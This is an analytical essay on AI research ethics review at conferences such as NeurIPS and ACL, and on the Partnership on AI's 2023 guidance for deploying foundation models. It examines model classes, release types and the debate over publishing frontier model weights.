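NeurIPS reports differ on how many papers were flagged in 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 500 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, while the following year's organisers put the number at 474.

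Very few of these papers failed on ethical grounds. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper because the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference conditionally accepted eight others and eventually accepted them all. NeurIPS also rejected one dataset paper that year, partly for ethical reasons. In 2022 the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers they found troubling, and left the decision to others.

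Language-processing conferences have similar records. In 2021, NAACL sent about 150 papers to its ethics committee and conditionally accepted seven, one of which it ultimately rejected, according to Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs counted 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full review and four received a recommendation to reject.

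A low rejection rate is roughly what the Partnership wanted, because its guidance reserved restrictions for rare cases. The inconsistent flagging is more of a problem. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. When two ethics reviewers examined the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem at all.

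Late in the 2021 process, the organisers searched the submissions for certain keywords and found risky papers that nobody had flagged, including some on surveillance and on generating faces and voices. The hypothetical team's paper on turning one photograph into a fake video could easily have been among them.

This makes the yearly totals hard to interpret. The share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which NeurIPS (2023) saw as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But NeurIPS had also started requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific concern, which may have discouraged casual flags. The share rose to 5.48% in 2024, according to NeurIPS, but it seems unlikely that this was because researchers had become less ethical.

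NeurIPS also moved away from the kind of review the Partnership had in mind. From 2021 it gave every flagged paper an ethics review, even those it was likely to reject anyway, because it wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". Ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to discuss a problem more fully. Sometimes they asked for a different dataset or for restrictions on distributing data and code. Those restrictions were the closest they came to the restricted access the Partnership suggested.

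The Partnership returned to the subject in 2022 with *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. By then NeurIPS was in its third year of ethics reviews, but Luccioni and colleagues report that participants still asked whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, a question the call for papers had answered in 2020.

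### The code of ethics and the rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*. Under the code, authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring people to agree to a code of conduct before they get access. This is more specific than anything in the 2021 recommendations.

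The code also encourages authors to make code and weights accessible so that outsiders can examine their work. NeurIPS does not explain what authors should do when a model is risky but outsiders have good reason to examine it. Its reading list includes the Partnership's guidance on synthetic media but not the 2021 recommendations.

For 2025 and 2026, NeurIPS required the checklist but not a separate section on broader impacts. Authors must also say whether their research conforms to the code of ethics. They can answer "N/A", which means they have not reviewed the code.

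NeurIPS's guidance on reducing harm has become slightly weaker. In 2022 the conference told authors who identified negative effects that they "should" discuss ways to mitigate them, such as gated release, which limits who can obtain a model. The version that accompanies *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a paper on forecasting the activity of neurons, uses "could" instead of "should".

In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS reserves the right to respond to violations of the code by rejecting a paper, revoking its publication status after the conference, informing the authors' institutions and imposing sanctions at future conferences. It expects to use these powers rarely. NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that the process is not disciplinary, that the ordinary reviewers and chairs make the decisions, and that rejection is for gross violations. When it rejected papers in the past, it invited the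 authors to revise and resubmit them.

These rules resemble a binding limit in that authors accept them by submitting a paper, other people check the work, and NeurIPS can impose a penalty. But the rules don't make clear when safeguards are required, because NeurIPS does not define a high risk of misuse. Nor does it say which safeguards are sufficient. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a model needs any safeguards, and judging by the 2021 figures, they often would.

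### Reviews inside laboratories

The Partnership's recommendations to research leaders are harder to trace because laboratories do not have to publish their internal decisions. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched major ethics reviews of their own by 2022, partly to help decide which projects to approve. These resemble the early review the Partnership recommended. But Luccioni and colleagues write that the institutions cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus, and the account does not mention the Partnership.

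The NeurIPS organisers' account warrants some caution because they had an obvious interest in showing that their work was influential. They also do not describe how the internal reviews worked or whether any stopped or delayed a publication.

Laboratories had reasons to set up reviews without prompting from either organisation. The Partnership on AI's project page lists several benefits for companies: fewer legal and public-relations problems, more public trust, reassurance for employees, and evidence of due diligence to show regulators. These benefits make companies more likely to adopt some kind of review, but they could get many of them from a fairly superficial one.

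The Partnership also recognised that a cumbersome process might lead researchers to avoid review, so it suggested identifying low-risk work quickly to let reviewers concentrate on the rest. If extensive reviews became the industry standard, they would disadvantage small organisations, which have fewer people to carry them out.

There is little sign of the formal recognition the Partnership wanted for people who identify harms. Abuhamad and Rheault had suggested an award for the best impact statements. For 2025, NeurIPS listed a Test of Time award, the Sejnowski-Hinton Prize and best-paper awards, and described the winners in terms of their technical contributions. Laboratories may thank people privately.

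### Telling safety from secrecy

As the Partnership warned, safety can be a pretext for commercial secrecy. But the two motives can also coincide, because the details that would help someone misuse a system may also help a competitor copy it.

The Partnership on AI describes incentives both to release research and to withhold it. Researchers want publications for their careers, and a company can gain market power by releasing software that everyone else builds on. But a company may also want to protect its advantage, and a cautious manager may block harmless research because not publishing feels safer. A laboratory that published half as many papers as before might therefore have become more careful, more competitive or busier with products, and a count of papers would not show which.

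Conference checklists also do little to show why a paper leaves out details. In 2021 NeurIPS asked authors whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. Authors could answer "no" without explaining why, so a company protecting a trade secret could give the same answer as a company worried about misuse. NeurIPS now requires accepted papers to disclose funding and competing interests, which gives readers some context but not the reason a particular detail is missing.

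One of the Partnership's own ideas would probably work better. It suggested a pool of outside experts who would sign non-disclosure agreements and advise on difficult publication decisions, so that companies could show them unpublished work without revealing it to competitors. The Partnership thought it could coordinate the pool, which might include security specialists, social scientists and representatives of affected communities. Organisations that followed the experts' advice might receive a certificate. Such experts could at least judge whether the danger was real, although a company with something to hide would have little reason to consult them.

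A company can also make its explanation more credible by announcing when it will reconsider. In what the Partnership calls periodic evaluation, a developer names a date on which it will decide whether new developments justify releasing more. OpenAI's six-month review of its GPT-2 strategy was similar. Concerns about misuse may fade as defences improve or others publish similar work. A company mainly protecting a trade secret would be less willing to commit to a date, and it would find it awkward to explain a further delay once the original danger had passed.

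### Models that never reach a conference

Conference reviewers can only assess what authors submit, and the Partnership on AI acknowledged in 2021 that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. A company can post a model's weights online or offer the model to customers through its own service without any conference's approval.

The threat of rejection also matters much less to a company that earns its money from customers than to a university researcher who needs publications. The company's researchers may still want to publish, but they can submit a paper about one technique without having the conference review the release of the full model.

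Even when authors submit a paper about the model, the ethics review may come after the model's release. In 2026 the main period for NeurIPS ethics reviews ran from 6 to 20 July, with emergency reviews continuing until 13 August. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before or during this time, partly so that other scientists can use the work promptly, and it tells reviewers not to search for them. An ethics reviewer might therefore recommend gated release for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If NeurIPS rejected the paper, or later revoked its publication status, those people would still have the weights.

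## How the 2023 guidance sorts models and types of release

The Partnership on AI wrote its October 2023 guidance for model providers, including companies that release models without submitting anything to a conference. A music generator and a general-purpose chatbot pose very different risks, so each provider fills in a short form on the Partnership on AI's website and receives a list of tasks based on its answers.

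The provider picks one of three model types and one of four release types, and notes whether the release is a major update to an existing model. The website then displays a selection from 22 guidelines. At the launch, the Partnership on AI said the AI community had previously lacked consensus on these categories. Nobody checks a provider's answers, so the definitions must be clear enough for providers to classify their models correctly.

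### Three model types

For each type, the Partnership gives a description, some questions and at least one example. A model can belong to a type even if only one of the answers is yes.

A "specialized narrow purpose" model performs a tightly defined task. The guidance's questions for identifying one are whether the model serves a narrow domain, has capabilities that are less useful in other contexts, and carries a lower risk of misuse. The only example given is music generation.

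The "advanced narrow and general purpose" category is much broader. It includes models that are useful in many contexts, handle several kinds of media, or generate text, audio or video that people find hard to distinguish from reality. It also includes any model that someone could misuse for impersonation, disinformation, or a chemical, biological or cyber attack, even if the model has only one purpose. The examples range from voice impersonation and scientific models to GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama.

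"Paradigm-shifting or frontier" models are cutting-edge general-purpose models that significantly advance capabilities beyond the current state of the art. The Partnership asks four questions about them:

- Does the model enable significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art?
- Does it use far more parameters or computing power than current standards, demonstrating a breakthrough in training at scale?
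- Does it show evidence of self-learning that exceeds current AI?
- Does its provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world through released interfaces or applications?

The only example is "extremely large multimodal models", which work with several kinds of media. The Partnership does not name one.

Many models fit two types because a single yes is enough to qualify for a type. A music generator that convincingly imitates a living singer serves a narrow domain, but people may also mistake its audio for the real thing. A model that only designs proteins is narrow too, yet someone might use it to develop a biological weapon. The Partnership tells providers to choose the type of higher capability when a model does not fit into one category, so both of these models would count as advanced. The rule is sensible for a safety document, but it gives each question a lot of weight,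 especially the ones that can move a model into the frontier class.

### Four types of release

In an open access release, the provider publishes at least the model's weights. In a restricted release, the provider keeps the weights private and offers the model through a service it controls.

Closed development means that only the provider's staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release shares a technique, a demonstration or a fine-tuned version of an existing model. A model may also count as a research release if it performs worse than commercial equivalents or would need much more work before a company could sell it. Partnership on AI explained in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024) that research releases do not need the same extensive guardrails as products that could affect millions of users.

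These categories also overlap. Suppose a university group fine-tunes a language model and posts the weights online to demonstrate a new training method. The release is open access because it includes the weights, but its purpose is to showcase research. The Partnership describes research releases as restricted in some way, which suggests this one is open access, but also as a way to let others build on the work, which suggests it is a research release. The instruction to choose the higher class applies only to model types, so it doesn't determine which release category to use. If the model is advanced, the group would receive 19 guidelines for an open release and 10 for a research release.

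The meaning of closed development has also shifted. In 2023 it meant a stage before any public availability. In November 2024 the Partnership on AI used a similar label for models that companies build into their own products without a public release, as they often do with recommender systems. A company that builds a model into its search engine could now argue that the model falls under closed development, although the 2023 definition of restricted release also covers models behind a proprietary interface. The company would have reason to prefer the closed category, which has far fewer guidelines.

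A provider that plans a staged release selects the current stage on the form and returns to it as its plans progress. It should also revisit the guidelines after a major update, such as adding video to a text-only model or connecting a model to live databases that greatly expand its knowledge.

### The 22 guidelines

The Partnership on AI groups the guidelines by stage, with a final group that applies throughout a model's life.

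| Stage | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Research and development (5) | Scan for new risks; practise responsible iteration; assess security vulnerabilities; produce a "pre-systems card"; establish risk management |
| Before deployment (6) | Evaluate the model internally; arrange external evaluations; carry out red teaming; report publicly on the model; write documentation for developers who build on it; establish safeguards |
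| After deployment (4) | Monitor the model; report incidents; establish decommissioning policies; develop standards for transparency reports |
| Societal impact (7) | Support outside inspection; source labour responsibly; check effects on human rights; provide feedback channels; measure environmental impact; disclose synthetic content; disclose severe risks to the labour market |

The list is varied because the Partnership counts many kinds of harm as safety risks, from bioweapons and cyberattacks to biased output and poor treatment of the workers who label training data. Some of the guidelines have little to do with release, such as paying data workers more than the local living wage, which is good practice whether or not a company publishes a model's weights.

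Responsible iteration applies only to frontier models. Before development, the provider forecasts what the model will be able to do. The provider then starts with a smaller version, tests it for risks, fixes the problems it finds and updates the forecast. Next, it deploys the model in limited, experimental settings and studies the effects before considering a full deployment. This is staged release, except that the first stages take place inside the laboratory. The Partnership calls responsible iteration an emerging and less-explored guardrail.

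The pre-systems card is a plan that a frontier provider writes before research begins, describing the intended training data, tests, safety evaluations and development team. The provider submits it to regulators where the law requires this. The Partnership also recommends a review by independent experts and a written "safety case" that explains why the model is safe enough to develop. Most documentation of AI models appears at release, when the provider has already spent the money, so an earlier card could give outsiders a better chance to influence the project.

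In internal evaluations, the provider's own staff look for bias, harmful output and foreseeable misuse. External evaluations give outside researchers controlled access to the model for the same purpose. For frontier models, the Partnership says outsiders should also have enough access, computing power and time to evaluate the model properly before deployment. It acknowledges that robust auditing by third parties is still an open challenge. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to get around the model's protections or make it do something harmful.

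Safeguards depend heavily on the type of release. In a restricted release of an advanced or frontier model, the provider can verify who its users are, limit the number of requests, filter content and enforce its terms of use. A provider that releases an advanced model openly should publish a licence that prohibits harmful uses and build in safety features that users cannot easily remove. In a November 2024 checklist based on its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), the Partnership on AI wrote that research on such features was still at a fairly early stage. The guidance had therefore set a minimum that providers may not have known how to meet.

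A provider that hosts its model can monitor it directly for misuse, while the provider of an open model mostly has to rely on what people report on forums and in code repositories. Decommissioning policies set out when to withdraw a model. A provider that hosts the model can limit it to fewer uses, suspend it or retire it, but one that has published the weights can only stop hosting them or change the licence for future use.

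### Baseline and recommended practices

Most guidelines, including the one on red teaming, contain two levels of advice. Baseline practices are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices go further.

The baseline practices for an advanced model start with repeated testing during development by the provider's staff and outside experts. The provider should then address the risks they find, adapt its deployment plans and disclose the findings responsibly. The recommended practices are to choose outside testers who are adequately independent and have an incentive to find flaws, and to help improve red-teaming methods across the field.

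Suppose a company hires outside experts to test an advanced model but pays them a bonus if the launch goes ahead on time. It might still claim to meet the baseline, because it did commission outside testing, but it would clearly fall short of the recommended practice. If the model were instead a frontier model in a restricted release, the company would also fall short of the baseline, because the Partnership includes the testers' incentives and independence in the baseline for those releases.

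The same practice can therefore be optional for one model and a minimum for another. For example, a developer might try to remove a model's safety features through further training before release, as a malicious user might do afterwards. The Partnership makes this a baseline practice for advanced open models but only a recommended one for specialized models.

The Partnership does not set thresholds at either level, such as how many hours of red teaming are enough or what result should stop a release. In nearly every list, one baseline practice is for the provider to establish its own processes for deciding when not to release a model. A provider could therefore follow the guidance with either strict or vague criteria.

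### How many guidelines apply

The number of guidelines on the website varies from 5 to 22, except for frontier models with open weights, which have no list.

| Model type | Closed development | Research release | Restricted release | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Advanced | 5 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Frontier | 8 | 13 | 22 | No list |

Five guidelines appear in every list: scanning for new risks, assessing security, establishing risk management, evaluating the model internally and sourcing labour responsibly. Three apply only to frontier models: responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and disclosure of severe risks to the labour market.

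The Partnership on AI says its guidelines are more extensive for more capable models and more widely available releases. The number of guidelines mostly follows this pattern, but it does not rise when a provider moves from restricted to open release. An advanced model has 19 guidelines either way, and a specialized model has one fewer under open release. The guideline dropped is the one on supporting outside inspection, possibly because outsiders can already examine a model whose weights they have, although they may still need information about its training data. The provider of an open model can also do less after release.

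Simply counting the guidelines can obscure differences in how strong they are. For a specialized model in closed development, the guidelines on scanning for risks and assessing security contain only recommended practices, so they set no minimum. In a restricted release, support for outside inspection is a baseline practice for specialized and frontier models but, oddly, only a recommended one for advanced models. The Partnership also allows providers of frontier models, but not of advanced models, to omit details from their public reports if disclosure would be dangerous enough.

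In the list for closed frontier models, the website mistakenly printed the text about pre-systems cards under the heading on security vulnerabilities. A provider could not tell whether it needed to write a card, protect its model from theft, or both. In its 2024 checklist for these models, the Partnership on AI restored the security advice and left out the card. It also made outside red teaming, which it had previously only recommended, part of the baseline.

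The largest change in the table is between advanced and frontier models in an open release. The provider of an advanced model receives 19 guidelines, while the provider of a frontier model receives two short paragraphs that advise starting with restricted access. Classification therefore matters much more for an open model than for a restricted one, which gains only three guidelines by moving up a class.

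### No threshold for computing power or capability

The Partnership on AI sets no numerical threshold for the frontier class. It describes computing power only relative to "current standards", and it gives no test score above which a model's capabilities count as significantly more advanced than those of competing models.

According to Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), the European Union's newly negotiated AI Act appeared to exempt open foundation models trained with fewer than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A developer can estimate the total before training begins and check it afterwards, and two people with the same records should get roughly the same answer.

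The Partnership had a decent reason not to do this. It wanted to avoid equating a model's size or generality with its risk. A small model that clones voices can do more harm than a large one that summarises documents. In its response to a US government consultation, the Partnership on AI (2024) also pointed to a debate about how well a definition based on computing power tracks frontier capabilities. But these are arguments against relying on computing power alone. The guidance could have set a clear threshold based on a measured capability, such as success at a set of hacking tasks, without treating large models as dangerous by default.

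Companies have since written thresholds of this kind for themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares 12 company policies, including those of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One common element is a capability threshold, the point at which a specific ability would pose a severe risk and require new protections. Partnership staff members Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) wrote in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that risk thresholds that might weigh against open release were "not yet articulated".

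Because the guidance sets no fixed threshold, a model's class can change while the model stays the same. If a company trains a model that is far better than any other, it is a frontier model when training ends. Once rivals catch up, perhaps six months later, it no longer advances the state of the art. Unless another frontier question applies, it is then an advanced model, and the company can use the list for open release.

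This is reasonable if the rivals have published their weights, because one more open model of similar ability may add little risk. It makes less sense if the rivals have kept theirs private. The state of the art has moved, but nobody outside a few companies has the weights of a model this capable, and publishing them could still greatly expand what malicious users can do. The Partnership does not distinguish between these cases or specify whether the state of the art includes unreleased models.

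A relative definition has the advantage that nobody has to keep raising a number. One chosen in 2023 would probably look far too low by 2026. But a relative definition needs maintenance too, because providers need recent examples to understand what counts as a significant advance. The Partnership promised regular updates to its categories. Its project page, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, lists nothing newer than November 2024.

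The frontier questions are also hard to answer in time. A provider should produce a pre-systems card before research begins, but it may not know whether the model will be a frontier model until it has trained and tested it. Forecasting the model's capabilities would help, but the Partnership recommends forecasting only to providers of frontier models. A cautious company would therefore have to assume that any ambitious project will produce a frontier model.

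The classes are not ordered very well by danger. A model belongs in the advanced class if someone could use it in a biological attack, but a model can belong in the frontier class because it can act through an interface. A model that books restaurant tables could therefore rank above one that helps people make a pathogen. The second model's provider should still discover the danger in its evaluations and adapt its plans, but it would not learn of the danger from the model's class.

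*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes sorting models differently, into tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Under this approach, a rival's progress would not by itself make a model eligible for wider release. But someone would have to decide what evidence demonstrates safety, and developers would need to agree on tests that the Partnership did not try to specify.

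### Classifying a chatbot from 2023

ChatGPT should be easy to classify. The Partnership lists it, along with GPT-4, as an example of an advanced model. It was a restricted release, because people used it through OpenAI's website and could not download it.

Plugins cause the difficulty. OpenAI announced them in March 2023, seven months before the guidance appeared, to connect ChatGPT to other services. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that an online retailer could create a plugin that let the chatbot place orders for customers. OpenAI had also built one that let the chatbot run Python code and another that retrieved information through Bing. Connecting the chatbot to live information resembles the Partnership's example of a major update. Placing an order looks like acting in the real world, and running code looks like executing commands.

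One could therefore reasonably classify ChatGPT as a frontier model, because one yes to the questions is enough, its provider had released an interface that let it act, and the higher class applies in doubtful cases. But one could also reasonably argue that the questions only help to interpret the definition, which requires a significant advance on the state of the art. By October 2023, GPT-4 was part of the state of the art, and the Partnership had named it as an advanced model.

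The Partnership probably intended the second reading, since the first would contradict its own examples. But under the second reading, the question about real-world action adds little, because an agent would count as a frontier model only if it were also a major advance. The provider of a less famous chatbot with similar plugins would have no named example to rely on and might reasonably choose the frontier class.

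The disagreement would have made a modest difference for ChatGPT. OpenAI would have received 22 guidelines instead of 19, and somewhat stricter advice on outside testing. It could have assessed risks to the labour market and applied responsible iteration to its next version. GPT-4 already existed, so OpenAI could not have written a pre-systems card for it.

### Classifying an open-weight agent from 2026

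The same disagreement matters more for open models, which made up 65.7% of the 149 foundation models released in 2023, according to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* (2024).

In a hypothetical release in September 2026, a company publishes the weights of a general-purpose language model, along with an application that lets the model browse the web, edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The model is about as good as the best open models and somewhat worse than the best closed ones. This is realistic, because in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-ranked models on one index of AI capability were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average.

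The model does not advance the overall state of the art, and there is no sign of a breakthrough in scale. Nor would it be a significant advance on other open models, which some readers might think a better comparison because anybody can download and modify them. It is harder to judge whether the model shows self-learning beyond current AI, because the Partnership does not define the term. If the agent saves notes on its mistakes and performs better the next day, some people would call that self-learning, while others would say it is only storing useful information.

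The question about real-world action has a much clearer answer. The provider has released an application that lets the model execute commands, so the model is a frontier model on a literal reading of the 2023 text. The instruction to choose the higher class supports the same classification.

The Partnership on AI's later wording makes this less certain. In April 2024, it described the four questions as "considerations" in deciding whether a model meets the definition. In its November 2024 checklist, it wrote that a model "could be considered" a frontier model if it met "at least some" of the criteria, which may mean one or several. It also added the term "agentic AI" to the criterion about real-world action. Srikumar and colleagues mention self-learning and real-world action as features of the frontier models that need a cautious rollout, which may imply that an agent has to be a frontier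 model on other grounds first. On that reading, the company's model is advanced rather than frontier.

The company can also cite recent experience to argue for the lower class. If every model that can act through an application counts as a frontier model, the class includes many products that are months behind the leaders, and the word "frontier" no longer means much. But an agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot, even if a better agent already exists. Although the Partnership had a good reason to ask whether a model can act, it used the question to assign models to a class that it defined by novelty.

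The company could also change the model's classification without changing the model, by publishing only the weights and leaving the application to others. The Partnership asks whether the provider enables actions "through released interfaces or applications", and this provider would have released neither, so a strict reader would classify the model as advanced. But if other developers already offer suitable software for free, users could turn the weights into an agent within a day or so. A reader more concerned with foreseeable use would keep the model in the frontier class, especially if the company had trained it to operate a computer.

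If the company classed its model as advanced, it would receive the website's 19 guidelines for an open release, or the 15 measures that replaced them in the Partnership on AI's 2024 checklist, which spread responsibility among providers, hosting services and other developers. If it classed the model as frontier, it would receive no list for the release it had planned, only advice to start with restricted access. The company would choose the class itself, and it would have an obvious interest in deciding that its model was not a frontier model.

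## What the guidance says about withholding model weights

The Partnership on AI recommends that a provider that wants to publish a frontier model's weights "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" to build confidence in its risk management before it considers an open release. It recommends this because frontier models may have capabilities that nobody has tested enough in use, which leaves the risks uncertain. Once the field's practices and norms have matured, an open release "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated."

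The Partnership recommends that providers delay openly releasing their most capable models, and it lets the provider decide nearly everything about the delay. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) summarised this as a recommendation against openly releasing those models, which is roughly accurate when a provider has just finished training but leaves out that the recommendation is for a delay.

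### Who decides, and when

The advice to "err towards" restricted access is softer than a plain instruction to start with it, because it means leaning that way when in doubt. If the company with the open-weight agent accepted that its model belongs in the frontier class but felt no doubt about releasing it, it could publish the weights at once and argue that the advice didn't apply. This would be a stretch, since the Partnership thinks such models are uncertain by nature.

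The Partnership doesn't say how long "initially" should last. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, but a company that offered its agent through an interface for two weeks and then published the weights would also have started with restricted access. The Partnership also doesn't say how many stages there should be or what the company should learn from each.

The company also has to establish confidence in its risk management, and the most natural reading is that its own confidence is enough. Outsiders would have some influence on the evidence, because external evaluation and red teaming are baseline practices for a frontier model in restricted release, but the company alone would decide what to do next.

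The phrase about adequate safeguards comes closest to a test, but the Partnership doesn't specify which misuse the safeguards must prevent, how often they may fail, or who must find the demonstration convincing. It's also unclear whether the safeguards have to be part of the model. Srikumar and colleagues later proposed research on both model safeguards and society's readiness, including security protocols at biological laboratories. The company can't secure other people's laboratories, though it can train its agent to refuse dangerous requests.

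The company also can't control whether practices and norms mature. A cautious reader could conclude that even a provider with excellent safeguards should wait for the rest of the field, while a less cautious one could decide that the norms matured some time ago. The Partnership says only that open access "may" become viable, so it never identifies a point at which release is clearly fine.

If the company disagrees with this advice, it can publish the weights. The Partnership doesn't ask it to explain the decision, tell anyone in advance or get a second opinion. The guidance could have asked providers to publish their reasons for departing from the advice, which would have taken little effort and given outsiders something to check.

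*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a later catalogue of safety measures, describes a similar route with a somewhat higher bar. A developer first offers access through an interface, perhaps trains the model further for safety, and then releases the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The bar is higher because it concerns the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A company with the best safeguards available might reasonably call them adequate even though its model still posed a considerable risk. As in the Partnership's guidance, the developer makes the judgment itself.

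### Evidence from behind an interface

Restricted access is supposed to produce the evidence for a later open release, but much of that evidence may not apply once the weights are public. For a frontier model in restricted release, the Partnership on AI recommends identity checks, limits on requests, content filters and regular tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's protections. A company could run its agent this way for a year and see very little misuse, but that would mostly show that the controls worked. Once the company published the weights, people could run the agent on their own computers without the identity checks, the request limits or any filter on the company's servers.

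A more relevant test is to try to train away the model's safety features. This is a baseline practice for advanced models with open weights, but it is missing from the list for frontier models in restricted release, both on the website and in the Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist. A provider of a restricted frontier model could therefore follow every item on that list and start considering an open release without having run the test that matters most for that decision.

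This looks like an oversight. The test becomes more urgent once the provider releases the weights, but the Partnership never wrote a list for that stage.

A restricted stage is still useful because the company would learn what people try to do with the agent and might discover capabilities that its own staff had missed. The company could also let customers fine-tune the model through its interface, which would bring the stage closer to the conditions of an open release. OpenAI allowed this with GPT-3.5 in 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

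### The provider's own rules for not releasing

A separate guideline, on risk management, leaves each provider to define "when a model should not be released." The Partnership on AI gives enterprise risk management, independent safety boards and ethics reviews as examples. Because these are only examples, a provider could rely on an internal ethics review instead of an independent board.

Under this guideline, a company could set a real limit, such as not publishing the weights of any model that helps novices complete more than a certain share of the steps in a biological attack. But it could also satisfy the baseline by writing that it will not release models it considers too dangerous. The Partnership also wants providers to update their policies regularly, which is sensible, but a provider under commercial pressure could use an update to loosen its rule shortly before a launch.

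Outsiders may never see the rule, because publishing information about internal governance is only a recommended practice for frontier models in restricted release. For advanced models with open weights, whose release nobody can reverse, the guideline on risk management doesn't mention publication.

### Advanced models and the conditions for open release

The Partnership on AI allows providers of advanced models to publish weights straight away if they take certain precautions. The table gives the Partnership's main baseline practices for these releases.

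| Stage | What the provider should do at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Look for new risks, including dangerous capabilities such as persuasion; protect the model with comprehensive cybersecurity; set up risk management, including rules on when not to release |
| Before release | Evaluate the model internally and try to undo its safety features; give outside researchers controlled access and consult independent auditors; carry out internal and external red teaming; publish test results, limitations and a "key ingredient list" covering matters such as computing power and training data; write instructions for developers; publish a licence that prohibits harmful uses and build in safety features that are hard to remove |
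| After release | Follow public feedback for signs of misuse; provide a secure channel for reporting incidents and notify regulators of critical ones; decide when to stop hosting the model or change its licence; help develop standards for transparency reports |
| Throughout | Pay data workers more than the local living wage; assess effects on human rights; provide feedback channels; measure environmental impact; provide ways to disclose synthetic media |

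The list also covers support for outside inspection of the model and its training data, but only with recommended practices.

These conditions are fairly demanding, at least for a small provider. But nearly all of them concern work the provider should do, and none specifies a result that rules out release. If red teamers find that the model gives useful help with cyberattacks, the provider should address the risk and adapt its plans, but it decides how much adaptation is enough.

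The Partnership on AI notes in this list, and in the one for specialized models, that developers cannot recall released weights. Its advice on frontier models omits this point, though it would have been the best argument for waiting. A few months later, in its response to a US government consultation, the Partnership wrote that the irreversibility of open release is particularly relevant to frontier models.

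The frontier entry is short, so a company that publishes frontier weights against the Partnership's advice also has no list of precautions to follow, such as testing how easily people can remove the safety features, writing a licence and watching for misuse. The Partnership may have worried that a list would look like permission. But a company that has already decided to publish would do less harm by following the 19 guidelines for advanced models than by following none, and a sensible one would treat them as a minimum.

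### How GPT-4 left the frontier

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before the Partnership published its guidance. Under that guidance, GPT-4 would clearly have counted as a frontier model, because it was a large advance on the chatbots people could already use. The Partnership would have advised OpenAI to start with restricted access and wait for adequate safeguards.

By October, the Partnership on AI was listing GPT-4 as an example of an advanced model. If OpenAI, which had kept the weights private, had used the website that month to get guidance on publishing them, it would have received the 19 guidelines for an open release. The advice would have changed largely because the state of the art now included GPT-4 itself, and OpenAI would not have needed to demonstrate any new safeguard.

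After the change of class, OpenAI would still have had to test the model, license it and build in durable safety features. But it would no longer have had to consider whether its safeguards were good enough to justify open release.

There is some reason to relax the advice after seven months. The Partnership's stated worry about frontier models is that people have not tested them enough in use, and by October a great many people had used GPT-4. But they had all used a version that OpenAI hosted and could change whenever it found a problem, so their experience is weak evidence of what people would have done with the weights.

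*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which the Partnership quoted in its response to the US government, ties restrictions to assessed risk instead. If an assessment finds that a model is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, even if it is later enhanced, the developer needs no extra restrictions on deployment. If some uses would seriously threaten public safety, the developer should add guardrails such as identity checks for customers and limits on fine-tuning. A competitor's launch would not change which restrictions apply, but a better defence against the threat might. This approach depends heavily on accurate assessments, because a developer that missed a dangerous capability would release the model with too few restrictions.

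### The argument over openness

The public comment period on the guidance ended in January 2024, during a wider debate about open models. President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, to study models with widely available weights. The Partnership sent the NTIA its views and held a workshop on the subject on 11 April with GitHub, a platform where developers share code. About 50 people from companies, universities and civil society attended.

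Bommasani and colleagues had set out the case for openness the previous December, and Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, two of the group, later contributed to the Partnership's report on open models. Their brief describes three benefits:

- **Competition.** Small businesses can choose among many models, often at lower cost, and a few closed developers have less power to decide which uses are acceptable.
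- **Research.** Scientists need the weights for some kinds of work, such as studying how a model functions internally.
- **Scrutiny.** In a 2023 index of transparency, open developers scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed ones.

Bommasani and colleagues also questioned whether open models add much risk. They argued that risk should be measured as marginal risk, the extra danger compared with closed models or existing tools such as search engines. For example, spreading disinformation is harder than writing it, so making it easier to write may not change much. Some studies had found that language models gave dangerous information about bioweapons, but the same information was on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and a lot of skill.

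These points were reasonable for the models of 2023, but they apply less well to frontier models, which by definition can do things that earlier models could not. A search engine is a fair comparison for a chatbot that repeats published facts, but a weaker one for an agent that can plan an experiment and correct a user's mistakes.

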